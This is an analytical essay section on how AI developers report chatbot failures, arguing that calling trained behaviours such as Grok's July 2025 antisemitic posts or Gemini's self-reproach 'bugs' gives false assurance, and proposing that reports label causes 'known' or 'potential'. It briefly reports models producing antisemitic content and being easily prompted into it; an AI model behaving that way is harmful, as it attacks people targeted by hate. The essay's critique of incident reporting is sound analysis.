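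### When a trained behavior is reported as a fixed bug

A report that a bug is now fixed implies that the cause was outside the model, that it is gone, and that earlier tests of the model remain valid. If the failure was a trained behavior, those conclusions are unjustified, but customers may stop watching for the failure and safety testers may see no reason to examine the model again.

xAI described the cause of Grok's antisemitic posts of July 2025 as independent of the model. If the weights in fact made Grok unusually easy to prompt into antisemitism, a developer who ran them with different instructions needed a warning, and xAI's statement offered reassurance instead. Google's description of Gemini's self-reproach as a looping bug could have misled developers in the same way.

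A developer can declare a chatbot failure fixed too early, even when a bug caused it. On September 9, 2025, Anthropic listed the fault in Claude's sampling code as resolved. Three days later, it announced that the same fault had also affected Opus 3.

Still, there is a reasonable case for accepting such short reports. Most users want to know whether the product works again, and they would have to wait if a company had to explain the weights before announcing a repair. The changed instructions were also a cause of Grok's outbreak. Zeller looks for a failure's cause in the smallest difference between the situation where it occurs and the most similar one where it doesn't, and on July 8 that difference was the prompt update. Nearly every model will behave badly under some instructions, so a report can't list every weakness that another prompt might expose. Regulators also accept provisional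 answers. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the European Commission's reporting template covers the likely cause at first and leaves the definitive root cause to the final report.

This argument is convincing for faults that would harm any model. If a harness deletes a model's reasoning, restoring the reasoning fixes the problem adequately, and users don't need a theory of how the model learned to plan. The argument is much weaker when a different model would probably have behaved well under the same conditions, because fixing the bug then leaves part of the cause in place.

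A short report could still avoid false assurance by stating whether the company changed the weights and whether it tested for the failure under other instructions. It could also show how certain each technical cause is by labeling it "known" or "potential", as in one classification system that Sidhu and colleagues describe. For Grok's posts, the update to the instructions would be a known cause and the weights a potential one.
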